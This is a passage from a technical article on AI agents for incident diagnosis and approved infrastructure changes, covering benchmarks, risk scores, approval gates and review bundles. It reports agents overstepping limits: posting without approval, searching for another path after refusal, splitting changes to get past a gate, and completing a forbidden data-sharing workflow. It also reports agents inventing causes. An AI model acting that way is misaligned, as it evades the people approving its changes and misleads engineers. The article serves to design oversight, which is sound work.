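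### How advice turns into a bad change

An outdated document can lead to an incident when an AI tool bases its advice on it. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal Amazon document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting that was to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

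Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed user error, along with systems that let the error spread too far. Limiting the spread would have helped no matter who made the mistake. But by Amazon's own account, the tool gave advice based on an old page, and the engineer acted on it. A visible date on the source might have prompted the engineer to check before making the change.

According to The Information, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reported that an engineer followed the flawed advice, and employees could then see sensitive user data without authorisation. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that no user data "was mishandled". The agent had slightly more reach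 than a read-only copilot because it could post. A copilot should return its answer only to the person who asked, who can check it before passing it on.

Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers about ARGUS and found that they trusted its diagnoses but doubted its recommended fixes. The researchers concluded that suggesting commands should be a separate function that needs explicit authorisation. This makes sense for copilots too, because a tired engineer can easily paste in a ready-made restart command, even though suggesting one does not raise the agent's autonomy level.

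### The copilot's duties

Bilal and colleagues' contract for a copilot requires an evidence trace, links to sources, marks showing how fresh the information is, redaction and rate limits. It contains no rollout duties because the agent changes nothing.

Links to source records guard against unsupported claims. Each claim needs its own link, because a list of sources at the end does not show which record supports which claim. Zhao and colleagues also recommend separating facts, inferences and recommendations. "Payment released at 14:00" is a fact that the engineer can confirm with one click, while "the release caused the slowdown" is an inference that needs more evidence.

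Freshness marks guard against outdated instructions and readings. Bilal and colleagues want each document to have a timestamp, a version and a record of its source, and the search system to note whether newer evidence exists. A runbook's last edit date is not enough, because someone may have fixed a typo yesterday in instructions that nobody has tried for a year.

Bilal and colleagues also sort documents into three trust classes, so that a stray remark in a chat carries less weight than an approved policy. The last column of the table applies their classes to a copilot.

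| Trust class | Examples | How a copilot should present it |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Policies stored as code, signed configuration baselines, ownership records | As the official position, with its date |
| Advisory | Runbooks, tickets, reviews of past incidents | As guidance to check against the live system |
| Untrusted | Chat logs, documents from outside, log text that users can influence | As a lead only; no change should rest on it without an independent check |

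No single class fits all telemetry. A metric may be accurate but incomplete, and a log line may contain text that a customer typed or an attacker planted. Trust is also separate from freshness, since a signed configuration baseline is authoritative even when the live system has drifted from it. The copilot's own summaries also need a class, because if the team saves a mistaken one in a ticket, the copilot may retrieve it months later as support for the same mistake. Treating old summaries as advisory and recording whether anyone confirmed them reduces that risk.

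Redaction keeps secrets and personal data out of summaries. It works best before the text reaches the model, because the model cannot repeat data it never received. A second check on the output can catch what the first one missed. Too much redaction can hide useful patterns, such as when removing every customer number hides the fact that only one customer's payments are failing. Replacing each customer number with its own made-up label, used consistently, keeps the pattern visible.

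Rate limits protect the systems that the copilot searches. During an outage, twenty engineers may ask it questions at once, and each question may start several large log searches. This could slow down the monitoring tools when people need them most. ARGUS caps the number of calls in each investigation and reuses the earlier result when the model repeats a query. However, the cap may prevent the search that would have found the cause, so the summary should mention when the copilot stopped early.

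### What a copilot saves

In an early study from 2023, Ahmed and colleagues at Microsoft evaluated the causes and fixes that models suggested for more than 40,000 past incidents. The models were given only each incident's title and summary. Current copilots can search live data, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

At Interop Tokyo, engineers evaluated only 389 of the chatbot's about 4,000 answers and rated 68.1% of those 389 as helpful. These ratings do not show whether the network recovered sooner. Specialists from equipment vendors rated only 43.8% of answers positively, though they rated just 32. Nakamura and Eguchi think their ratings were low because the specialists had received slides instead of a briefing and often asked for things the chatbot could not do. One asked for a device's product name, which the chatbot could not look up. A short explanation of what a copilot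 can and cannot access may help as much as a better prompt.

Kramer and colleagues found a clearer benefit when people edited the model's drafts. Two analysts preferred the edited summaries to the original human-written summaries in 77% of cases, and the original ones in 11%. But the editors were working on closed incidents and had time to check the facts.

The best evidence on live incidents comes from Google's Incident Hypothesis, which gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and suggests how to verify it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it reduced the mean time to mitigate by 10% in an A/B test, which compared incidents with and without the tool. They also credit Google's Investigation Dashboards with a reduction of roughly 44%, but only for supported incidents. Engineers can start repairs from those dashboards, so the 44% figure does not measure read-only help.

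Google does not publish the number of incidents in the A/B test, how long it ran or the margin of error. It also does not report how often the hypothesis was wrong, or what happened when it was. An average saving can hide incidents that a wrong hypothesis made much longer. Suppose ten incidents would each have lasted an hour. If correct hypotheses shorten nine of them by ten minutes each and a wrong one lengthens the tenth by thirty, the average saving is still six minutes, or 10%. A team running its own trial should record whether each hypothesis was right and report the time to mitigate separately for the wrong ones.

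## Analyst: diagnosis with tools the agent chooses itself

An analyst chooses and runs its own queries, while a copilot leaves this to the engineer. Both agents have read-only tools. An engineer using a copilot has usually seen some of the telemetry by the time she forms a view, but an analyst gives her a conclusion based on the data it chose to fetch. If it never examined the database, its report may give her no reason to suspect the database.

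Bilal and colleagues also let the analyst use diagnosis tools, such as a dependency model, which maps which services call one another, or a causal graph, which records how faults spread between components. These tools can narrow down the possible causes before the language model reads any logs.

### The investigation loop

When the alert about slow checkout arrives at 14:15, the shop's analyst works in a loop:

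1. It lists the explanations that fit the evidence so far.
2. It picks the query whose result would best separate them.
3. It updates the list with the result.
4. It reports a cause, hands over to a person, or returns to step 2.

Suppose the agent starts with three possible explanations: the 14:00 payment release, a slow database, and an unusual number of customers. Each implies something about the result of every query the agent could run.

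| Query | If the release is at fault | If the database is slow | If there are more customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout response times | High | High | High |
| Calls to payment per minute | Up, because checkout resends slow calls | Up, for the same reason | Up |
| Orders started per minute | Normal | Normal | Up |
| Request traces of payment calls | Time lost inside payment's own code | Time lost waiting for the database | Delay spread over many services |

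All three explanations predict the same result for the first two queries, which are tempting because they produce dramatic graphs. Bilal and colleagues suggest measuring a query's value by how much it reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Three equally likely explanations have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The first two queries remove none of that. Counting orders has a one-in-three chance of identifying the right explanation and otherwise leaves two candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.67 bits remain, so the query removes about 0.92. The request traces would remove all 1.58 bits if they are complete.

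Bilal and colleagues build this idea into a score for a whole investigation:

TraceScore = Σ (Gain(τᵢ) − λ·c(τᵢ) − μ·V(τᵢ))

Here τᵢ is the agent's i-th tool call, c is its cost, and V is 1 if the call breaks a policy and 0 otherwise. The testers fix the weights λ and μ beforehand. They should also report violations separately, because otherwise enough useful queries could offset a forbidden one in the score. The score is a proposal for use within a single benchmark, where testers know the true cause. In a live incident, the agent can only estimate how useful a query will be.

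In the shop, the traces show that payment calls spend their time inside payment's own code. The agent marks the other two explanations as unlikely and keeps the evidence against them. It then looks for a result that could disprove its leading explanation. If some payment servers still run the old release, comparing their memory use with that of the updated servers is a strong test. The release is probably not the cause if memory use grows in both groups, but if it grows only on the updated servers, the agent can stop and report.

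### A recorded investigation

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records how several diagnosis systems handled the same fault. In a demonstration shop, a configuration error had left the inventory service with no running copies behind its address. The cart service looked broken because its calls to inventory were refused, while inventory showed no errors because no calls reached it.

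One system, the SQL agent, let a small model (GPT-6 Luna) write its own database queries over the telemetry. It used 31 steps. The agent listed the tables, then counted failed calls by service and saw that the cart service was failing. A log search returned 1,291 lines showing refused connections from cart to the inventory service's address. The agent then found that inventory's traffic had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. It checked inventory's logs and its place among the services, and named inventory as the cause.

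Two systems with more of the investigation fixed in advance identified cart as the cause. One followed a written procedure that did not include reading the logs. The other followed the chain of calls and inspected only the calls each service received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving any. A statistical method also missed inventory, because it ranked metrics by how far they had risen and inventory's request count had fallen.

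### How often current agents find the cause

OpenRCA, an early benchmark for such agents, contains 335 failures and more than 68 GB of telemetry. The best score was initially 11.34%. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, now lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models still solve well under half of the cases.

Bi and colleagues obtained much higher scores on 90 cases from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA. Each system ranked suspects, and the table shows how often the top-ranked one was a true root cause. A random guess would typically be right about 3% of the time.

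| Model | One call, with evidence selected by fixed rules | SQL agent | Codex, which writes its own analysis code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | Not run | 86.7% |

The columns show roughly what an agent gains by choosing its own queries, which is 8 to 13 points with the two smaller models but under 5 with GPT-6 Astra. An organisation with a strong model and a well-prepared evidence package may therefore gain little accuracy from moving up to an analyst. Bi and colleagues did not have the budget to test some other leading models, such as Anthropic's Fable.

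The gap between these scores and OpenRCA's has at least two explanations. OpenRCA tasks can require the time and reason of a failure as well as the faulty component, while Bi and colleagues scored only the component. They also screened 542 public cases and rejected 194, often because the period before the fault was already abnormal or because the telemetry showed no sign of the fault. Removing such cases makes the test fairer, but engineers still have to handle them in practice. Zhao and colleagues point out that live systems also have interacting faults and causes outside the monitored services, which most benchmarks leave out.

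Some tests no longer distinguish between the best models. In *RCA Bench*, a test from the vendor Edge Delta that includes harmless code changes made to look like the cause of the problem, GPT-6 Astra passed all 108 trials. A perfect score is more useful to a buyer who also knows how many other models have one.

### Written procedures or free choice

Many organisations would rather have an agent follow their runbooks than choose its own steps. Results from Flow-of-Action, a 2025 system, seemed to support that preference. Zhao and colleagues report that it located 64.01% of faults by following written procedures, against 35.50% for an agent that chose its steps freely.

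The newer comparison reverses that result. Bi and colleagues rebuilt Flow-of-Action from its paper, because its code was not available, and ran it with three mid-priced models from 2026. Flow-of-Action averaged 53.3%, while the three simpler designs, which left the reasoning to the model, averaged between 65% and 77%.

The two results only partly conflict because the test conditions differed. In the original work, the alert stated the type of fault, and the system used that to pick a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have given away part of the answer, so the system sometimes followed a procedure that did not fit. The models had also improved, and a weak model may well need structure that holds back a strong one. On the 17 cases with the widest range of telemetry, the rebuilt system matched Codex at 70.6%.

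Bi and colleagues suggest offering procedures as optional guidance. This seems right for an analyst, because a wrong step in a read-only search wastes time and the agent can abandon a runbook that does not fit. Limits on calls, data and time, however, should be mandatory.

### Right answers with weak support

The main failure at this level is what Bilal and colleagues call narrative drift, a coherent explanation that is only loosely connected to the system under investigation. Suppose the shop's analyst finds two database timeouts at 14:12 and a ticket about database maintenance. It reports that the maintenance used up the available connections and slowed checkout. The timeouts and the ticket are real, but the agent has no record linking them.

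Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, measured how often agents have that link. They built 500 cases from faults that experimenters had deliberately introduced. Knowing each fault, they could work forwards from it to the symptom and label every step on the way. They then tested 11 leading models:

- In 76.0% of cases, the agent named at least one service that was truly a root cause.
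- In 61.5%, it also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path.
- In 20.7%, it named the complete set of root causes and nothing else.

Roughly one in five of the correctly identified services therefore came without a sound explanation. An agent might blame the payment release because it was the latest change. It would be right in this incident, but an agent that reasons this way will also blame harmless releases. The 20.7% matters for repairs because an engineer who fixes only one of two causes may see checkout slow down again. These figures are averages over models available by June 2026, so the best current models may do better.

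Agents also invent causes. Zhao and colleagues report invented causes in up to 40% of cases on ORCA-bench, a set of 1,079 on-call tasks on a single live test system. Access to the source code changed every measure in the benchmark, so an agent's score depends on what it can read as well as on its model.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studied 5,000 recorded investigations to find where agents went wrong. Successful agents mostly stayed with the services the fault had affected and used the evidence they retrieved. Unsuccessful agents more often strayed to unaffected services or left decisive evidence unused. A prototype the researchers built to counter the common mistakes raised accuracy in all 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 points.

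Better prompts alone seem to help less. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports a test of five models on all of OpenRCA, with the failures sorted into twelve types. The most common types appeared in both strong and weak models, and rewording the prompts did not eliminate them.

Testing only the final answer will miss most of this. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) criticises the common practice of comparing the wording of an agent's diagnosis with a reference text, because similar wording can hide a partly wrong diagnosis. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) instead scores both the component an agent named and the key evidence it consulted.

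Reviewers can score a single report in a similar way by counting the causal links that the evidence supports. The shop's causal chain has five links: the release makes memory grow, full memory causes pauses, pauses slow payment calls, slow calls make checkout resend them, and the resent calls slow everything further. If the evidence trace supports four of them, the report scores 80%, and the reader knows which link to check. Bilal and colleagues would also count whether the agent ran the tests that could have disproved its explanation.

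### Stopping too early and searching too long

In the inventory case, the procedure-following system named cart as the cause in its first round after finding alarming readings there, without checking what cart depended on. The shop's analyst would make the same mistake if it stopped at checkout. A simple safeguard is to require at least one query about the suspected component's dependencies.

Other agents keep searching without getting closer to the cause. Hugging Face published results for ITBench-AA, a diagnosis test that deducts marks for naming extra causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%. The longer an agent investigates, the more components it finds that look abnormal, and it may add them to its answer.

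Bi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the same model more reasoning effort. The agents made more queries and took 1.5 to 4 times as long, but gained only 2 to 4 points. A stronger model made fewer queries and gained 14 to 18 points. GPT-6.1 Sol with the SQL agent was right in 85.6% of cases and took 45 seconds per case. The most accurate setup reached 88.9%, but took 277 seconds and cost about 26 cents per case. That cost hardly matters during an outage, but the extra delay may, because it could mean almost four more minutes of slow checkout.

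### Several agents with one false assumption

Some designs use a team of agents that examine different evidence and vote. Suppose the shop has one agent for logs, one for metrics and one for request traces. All three take 14:15, the time of the alert, as the start of the incident, and compare the readings after it with those from ten minutes before, when the faulty release was already running. They agree that payment has hardly changed, which looks like confirmation even though all three relied on the same wrong start time.

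Zhao and colleagues treat agreement among agents without independent evidence as a warning sign. They judge that voting reduces shared errors but does not remove them. They recommend dividing work among agents only where their data, tools, permissions or checking duties differ. One agent might only look for evidence against the leading explanation, or an ordinary program might check the dates and service names. For the shop, a program that looks up the last deployment before the alert would expose the wrong start time.

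Asking one agent the same question several times has a similar weakness. Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna three times on every case. With Codex, its accuracy was 62%, 69% and 76%, so disagreement between runs is a useful sign that a weak model's answer is uncertain. But each of its two query-writing setups failed on 14% to 16% of cases in all three runs. If the runs all name the same wrong service, a team that relies on agreement will trust the wrong diagnosis.

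### What a read tool can still damage

Even read-only queries use resources on the system that answers them. If the analyst queries the live payment database for every slow transaction since midnight, the database may have to scan millions of rows while customers are trying to pay. The agent could then mistake the extra load for part of the incident. Log and metric stores are safer targets, but engineers also need them during an outage. One test case in Bi and colleagues' collection held 5.6 million rows of telemetry, and a careless query can scan all of them.

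Zhao and colleagues propose a broker, a program between the agent and its tools. Each tool has a declared cost, time limit and side effects, and the broker checks each call against these declarations before passing it on. It also removes secrets and enforces the budgets. In the shop, the broker could send the agent's database queries to a copy of the database and cancel any that run longer than ten seconds. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agent-specific rate limits at Google and circuit breakers that automatically stop an agent caught in a loop.

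Data exposure is a bigger problem with an analyst than with a copilot because nobody reads each query before it runs. To test whether only some customers are affected, an analyst might fetch names, addresses and order histories when a count by region would have been enough. The results go to the model, and the evidence trace keeps a copy. The trace therefore needs access rules at least as strict as those on the most sensitive source the agent can read.

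### The analyst's duties

The contract of Bilal and colleagues requires an analyst to deliver a set of hypotheses, pointers to the evidence for each, and checks for contradictions. Zhao and colleagues want each hypothesis to come with the evidence for and against it, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the other hypotheses. A reader can then see whether the agent seriously considered the database or merely listed it.

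They also propose an observation ledger. For every query, the agent records which hypothesis it was testing, what it expected to learn, the time range, the cost, and whether the answer was complete. Completeness is easy to neglect, but a search that finds no database errors is evidence against a database fault only if the database was sending its logs at the time. Without a completeness check, the agent tends to suspect the best-monitored services because they produce the most evidence.

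An analyst needs several budgets because it can get stuck in a way that never uses up one of them. Bilal and colleagues note that a planner that keeps producing empty or repeated plans may never increase its tool-call count. A limit on calls alone would not end that loop, but a time limit enforced outside the model would.

Besides an exhausted budget, Bilal and colleagues list four reasons for an agent to stop: missing evidence that the contract requires, observations that keep contradicting each other, explanations that the available data cannot separate, and any step that would exceed the agent's level. Software should enforce these rules wherever possible. An agent's stated confidence is a poor trigger for stopping until someone has compared it with results. For example, if an agent was right in only 35 of 50 cases where it claimed to be 90% sure, its accuracy in those cases was 70%.

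When the agent stops without an answer, it hands the investigation and the evidence trace to a person. Google's AI Operator, which also carries out repairs, posts its whole investigation history to the incident page when it cannot find the cause, so the engineer does not have to start again. For the shop, a useful handover might read: "The payment release is the most likely cause, but request traces are missing from 14:05 to 14:12. The database remains a possible cause, and its waiting times would show which is responsible." Putting the gaps near the top also helps protect a tired reader from automation bias.

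### Scoring the decision to stop

An analyst that always names a cause will sometimes mislead, and one that always hands over is useless. To measure the balance, Bilal and colleagues propose a stop score:

StopScore = Pr(stop | insufficient evidence) − Pr(stop | sufficient evidence)

The score is the share of incomplete cases in which the agent rightly stops minus the share of complete cases in which it needlessly stops, so it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a test replays 100 incidents. Fifty contain enough evidence to identify the cause. In the other fifty, the testers have removed one necessary kind of telemetry, such as the request traces. A hypothetical agent rightly stops in 42 of the incomplete cases and needlessly stops in 6 of the complete ones. Its score is 42/50 − 6/50 = 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72.

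The two rates must appear beside the score because very different agents can have the same score. The agents in the second and third rows below are also invented.

| Agent | Stops in 50 incomplete cases | Stops in 50 complete cases | Stop score | Conclusions without enough evidence | Needless handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilal and colleagues' example | 42 | 6 | 0.72 | 8 | 6 |
| A bolder agent | 36 | 0 | 0.72 | 14 | 0 |
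| A more cautious agent | 50 | 14 | 0.72 | 0 | 14 |

A team whose engineers tend to act on the analyst's report should prefer the cautious agent, but one with many minor incidents and few people might accept the bolder agent.

A team can also use these rates to predict how the agent will behave on the team's own mix of incidents. If only 10 in 100 incidents lack the necessary evidence, the agent in the first row will stop correctly in about 8 of those and needlessly in about 11 of the other 90. More than half of its handovers would then be unnecessary, and engineers might start to ignore them. The rates are uncertain because each comes from only 50 cases. A result of 42 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%.

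Someone other than the agent must decide which cases have sufficient evidence, because otherwise the agent would be judging its own performance. The stop score also doesn't measure whether the agent named the right cause when it continued. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy alongside the numbers of incidents attempted and eligible, since an agent can look accurate by attempting only the easy ones.

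### Diagnosis during live incidents at Google

Google's AI Alert falls between a copilot and an analyst because it may also suggest possible causes. It has only about two minutes per alert, so it queries many sources in parallel instead of following one lead for long. Google publishes no accuracy figure for it and says it is meant to supply facts that engineers can verify.

Investigation Dashboards go further into diagnosis. They run more than a hundred "troubleshooters" in parallel, small programs that Google's product teams wrote to check their own services for known symptoms. The system looks for abnormal readings, matches them with the alert, selects those worth investigating, and tries to determine whether one is the cause. Automatic anomaly detection alone increased the number of findings by 195%, though more findings help only if engineers can quickly dismiss the irrelevant ones.

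Google does not describe the comparison behind the dashboards' 44% reduction in time to mitigate. The figure also covers only supported incidents. Product teams probably write troubleshooters for faults they have seen before, so it is weak evidence of how well the dashboards would work on unfamiliar ones.

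## Planner-executor: proposed changes and approved execution

An analyst produces a report, and somebody else has to turn it into a change. A planner-executor drafts the change itself and applies it after approval. Bilal and colleagues describe this as the first level at which safety is a property of the whole system, not just of the agent.

### Drafting a change and applying it

The agent can draft changes fairly freely and write several alternatives, because a poor draft wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Drafting requires tools for reading and proposing, but no credential that can change a live system.

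Applying a change needs much tighter limits. Bilal and colleagues restrict this step to a short list of approved, safe tools. The shop's list might have three entries: set the payment service to one of its last three releases, switch a feature flag (a setting that turns a function on or off without a new release), and add payment servers up to a fixed maximum. Each tool should work only for a change that an engineer has approved.

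Similar-looking actions can carry very different risks. Bilal and colleagues note that moving traffic between front-end servers that store no data is usually low-risk, while replaying logs or changing which copy of a database accepts writes can lose or reorder data. They want each organisation to decide which actions are low-risk and which are high-risk, and to put those decisions in enforced policy, not in the agent's prompt.

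The exact form of a command matters too, because an agent may send it more than once. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes an agent system for Microsoft's Azure network in which every tool declares its inputs, the permissions it needs, and whether repeating a call gives the same result. Suppose the shop's tool accepts the command "go back one release". If the call succeeds but the reply gets lost, the agent tries again and payment ends up two releases back. The command "set payment to release 2.40" avoids this problem because it has the same effect however often the agent sends it.

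Once an agent has its first execute tool, its main failure changes from a wrong answer to what Bilal and colleagues call a "wrong change at the wrong time". The agent can now remove a healthy release because of a mistaken diagnosis, and even a sensible action can be dangerous at the wrong moment. For example, restarting half the payment servers may go unnoticed at 04:00, but at 14:20, while checkout is resending slow calls, the other half might collapse under the extra traffic.

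### One change from proposal to rollback

By 14:25 the evidence points to the payment release, and the shop's agent prepares a rollback. The change then goes through up to nine stages:

1. The agent submits a typed proposal, a record with fixed fields that software can check. It names the payment service, the current release (2.41), the target release (2.40) and the 40 servers involved.
2. A policy check compares the proposal with the organisation's rules. The agent may roll back payment, and no ban on changes is in force today.
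3. An invariant check confirms that the payment database would still be unreachable from the internet.
4. A dry run tries the change without touching the live system. The old release starts against a copy of today's database and processes recorded orders.
5. An engineer reviews the proposal and the test results, then approves, amends or refuses it.
6. The agent applies the change to a canary of one server, and monitoring software watches it for five minutes.
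7. If the canary stays healthy, the agent widens the rollout to ten servers and then to all 40, with a pause after each step.
8. Monitoring continues for another half hour, because some faults, such as a slow memory leak, take time to appear.
9. If failed payments exceed 1% at any point after stage 5, the agent undoes the change and puts release 2.41 back.

Stage 9 needs no second approval, because the engineer approved the trigger and the response along with the plan. Checkout will be slow again, but that is better than failed payments. The careful rollout also keeps most customers waiting while the canary runs, so a team might reasonably shorten that stage for a rollback it has performed many times.

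Stage 3 has the longest history in networking. Bilal and colleagues list four properties that network engineers commonly check: that one machine can reach another, that one machine cannot reach another, that traffic passes through a required point such as a firewall, and that traffic never travels in a loop. Batfish, an established tool, uses proposed configuration files to work out how a network would forward traffic. VeriFlow sits between the network's controller and its devices and blocks unsafe rules before they reach the devices. For software services, Bilal and colleagues suggest limits on response time and the number of users affected, a minimum remaining error budget (the amount of failure the service-level objective still allows), and a test that critical services stay reachable.

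When a check fails, their procedure has the agent propose safer alternatives and hand the task to a person, along with the evidence trace. Some agents will instead keep trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. The gates therefore have to cover every route to the live system, and several refusals in a row should end the attempt.

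Bilal and colleagues surveyed five planner-executors and found no evaluation that covered proposal, independent verification, execution and complete rollback together. Four of the five carried out limited actions, mostly in controlled settings. One of these four, based on GPT-4, worked through 150 Linux administration tasks in a sandbox. Malik reports production use in which every automatic rollback finished within its time limit, but does not say how many rollbacks there were.

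### Scoring the risk of a change

A change can satisfy every rule and still be too risky to give to an agent. Bilal and colleagues propose a simple score for this:

Risk = a·Blast + b·Novelty + c·(1 − Coverage)

Blast estimates the possible impact, and Novelty measures how far the change departs from known safe patterns. Coverage measures how well the tests exercise the parts the change touches. A configuration file may have excellent tests overall, but if none of them test the three lines the agent wants to edit, Coverage for this change is close to zero.

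Each term in the table is on a scale from 0 to 1, with illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The gate blocks any change that scores above 0.3.

| Change | Blast | Novelty | Coverage | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-flag rollback | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.10 | Passes |
| Payment rollback, tested with today's database | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.28 | Passes |
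| Payment rollback, not tested with today's database | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.37 | Refused |
| Access-rule edit on every server | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.70 | Refused |

The two payment rows differ only in their tests, so the agent can turn the refusal into a pass by running the missing test. The access-rule edit would still be refused with perfect test coverage. It would score 0.52 because it affects so many servers and is so unusual.

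The agent could try to get the edit through in pieces. If it limits the change to a tenth of the servers and raises coverage to 0.8, the score drops to 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.23, which passes, yet ten such pieces would still change every server. Working in small steps is good practice if each step waits for the result of the last, but the gate should also add up related changes over a period so that splitting a change doesn't get around the limit.

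A weighted sum also lets a good score on one term offset a bad score on another. With these weights, a familiar and fully tested change passes even with a Blast of 0.6. A separate limit on impact solves this. Malik's system checks which services and customers would suffer if an action failed, whether there is enough spare equipment to cover for the device, and whether other work in progress could make things worse. If the impact exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and passes the decision to a person.

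In Bilal and colleagues' gate, a change must pass the policy and invariant checks and stay within the risk limit, so a change that breaks a rule is rejected even if its risk score is low. The score combines rough estimates using weights that somebody chose, so 0.10 does not mean a 10% chance of failure. Even a flawless check covers only the properties it tests, using the information available at the time. The tool that applies the change may also fail halfway. The checks do not establish that the change will help. Rolling back a healthy payment release could pass them all and leave checkout just as slow.

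### The review bundle

An engineer cannot judge a rollback from a chat transcript or a button marked "approve". Bilal and colleagues specify a review bundle with six parts:

| Part | Contents for the payment rollback |
|---|---|
| Change | Payment from release 2.41 to 2.40 on 40 servers |
| Preconditions | Release 2.41 is still running; the database structure is still version 118; nobody else is changing payment |
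| Checks | Policy and invariant checks passed; dry run processed 5,000 recorded orders without errors |
| Canary plan | One server for five minutes, then ten, then all 40 |
| Rollback triggers and steps | Put release 2.41 back if failed payments exceed 1% |
| Pointers to evidence | Links to the deployment record, the memory graphs and the request traces |

A team can archive such a bundle and compare it with what the agent later did. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should also show whether the user can recover from the action. For the shop, the request might include "reversible within three minutes".

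Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a request matter. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and asked each person to approve or deny 12 actions that an agent proposed, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file. The request looked harmless, but the agent had built the file from the raw invoices.

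| What people saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the adjusted difference from the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a range that included no effect. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. The volunteers came from social media and judged office tasks, so engineers may do better on their own systems.

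Bilal and colleagues' bundle has no field for the combined consequence, and adding one would take little work. A statement such as "The old release cannot read the 3,100 orders placed since 14:00" is much harder to overlook than a version number. Hossain and colleagues take the facts for such statements from a record of the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's own account of them. They also tie each approval to the exact details that the person reviewed. If the agent later changes the target from one server to 40, the old approval no longer counts.

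### Instructions that fit several changes

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to send traffic from business partners through the inspection firewall and to keep refunds on the fast link, which bypasses that firewall. A refund from a partner fits both instructions, so it is inspected only if the agent puts the firewall rule first. Either order may pass every existing check, because nobody wrote down which instruction should take precedence.

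Bilal and colleagues turn this into a test. The instructions are ambiguous if two different changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, both pass the checks but send some class of traffic c from a source s along different paths:

Path(s, c) after Δ₁ ≠ Path(s, c) after Δ₂

In that case the agent should ask a short, specific question ("Should partner refunds go through the firewall?") instead of choosing a reasonable default. It should record the answer with the original instructions before writing the change. Overlapping rules and unclear priorities are the most common sources of the problem.

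The test works only if somebody looks for a second version. An agent that drafts only one plausible change will not discover the ambiguity, and the reviewer will see a tidy proposal that passed every check. Asking for two drafts that differ as much as the instructions allow is an easy way to expose such conflicts.

### A safe result reached through an unsafe state

A change can cause an outage while it is being applied, even if the final configuration works. Suppose router A sends internet traffic out through router B, and the agent proposes reversing this so that B sends traffic out through A. Both arrangements work, but if B switches first, it sends traffic to A while A is still sending it to B, and the traffic loops between them until A switches too. Switching A first avoids the loop, because both routers briefly send traffic directly to the internet.

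A check of the final configuration would accept either order. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the invariants I to hold in every state x_t that the system passes through, from the start of the rollout to its end at time T:

I(x_t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T

The number of states to check depends on how the agent applies the change. If 20 routers can switch in any order, any combination of old and new settings may occur, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, states. Changing one router at a time in a fixed order, and waiting for each to confirm, is slower but much easier to verify because there are only 21 states.

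Software releases have the same problem. During the payment rollback, releases 2.40 and 2.41 run side by side, so each must be able to read what the other writes. A dry run with only the old release would miss a conflict between them. The canary might reveal it if monitoring covers the other 39 servers as well as the one that changed.

### A system that has moved on since the check

Time passes between the checks and the change, especially when a person has to approve it. The shop's dry run finishes at 14:27. At 14:33 another team changes the structure of the payment database. The engineer, who is on a call with the support team, approves the rollback at 14:41, but the old release passed its test against the previous database structure.

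The preconditions in the review bundle guard against this if software tests them again immediately before the agent acts. Here the database is now at version 119 instead of 118, so the execute tool blocks the change and the agent has to repeat the dry run. Comparing a few version numbers takes far less time than repeating every check, but it misses any change the preconditions don't cover. Setting approvals to expire, perhaps after ten minutes during an incident, limits what else can change unnoticed.

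Another change could still arrive between the last test and the action. Malik's system largely prevents this by locking each device against other work, then recording the device's state before changing anything. The record also gives a rollback an exact state to return to. In an emergency, however, an agent that stalls while holding a lock can keep engineers out, so locks need a time limit and a way for the person on call to break them.

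### Approval without reading

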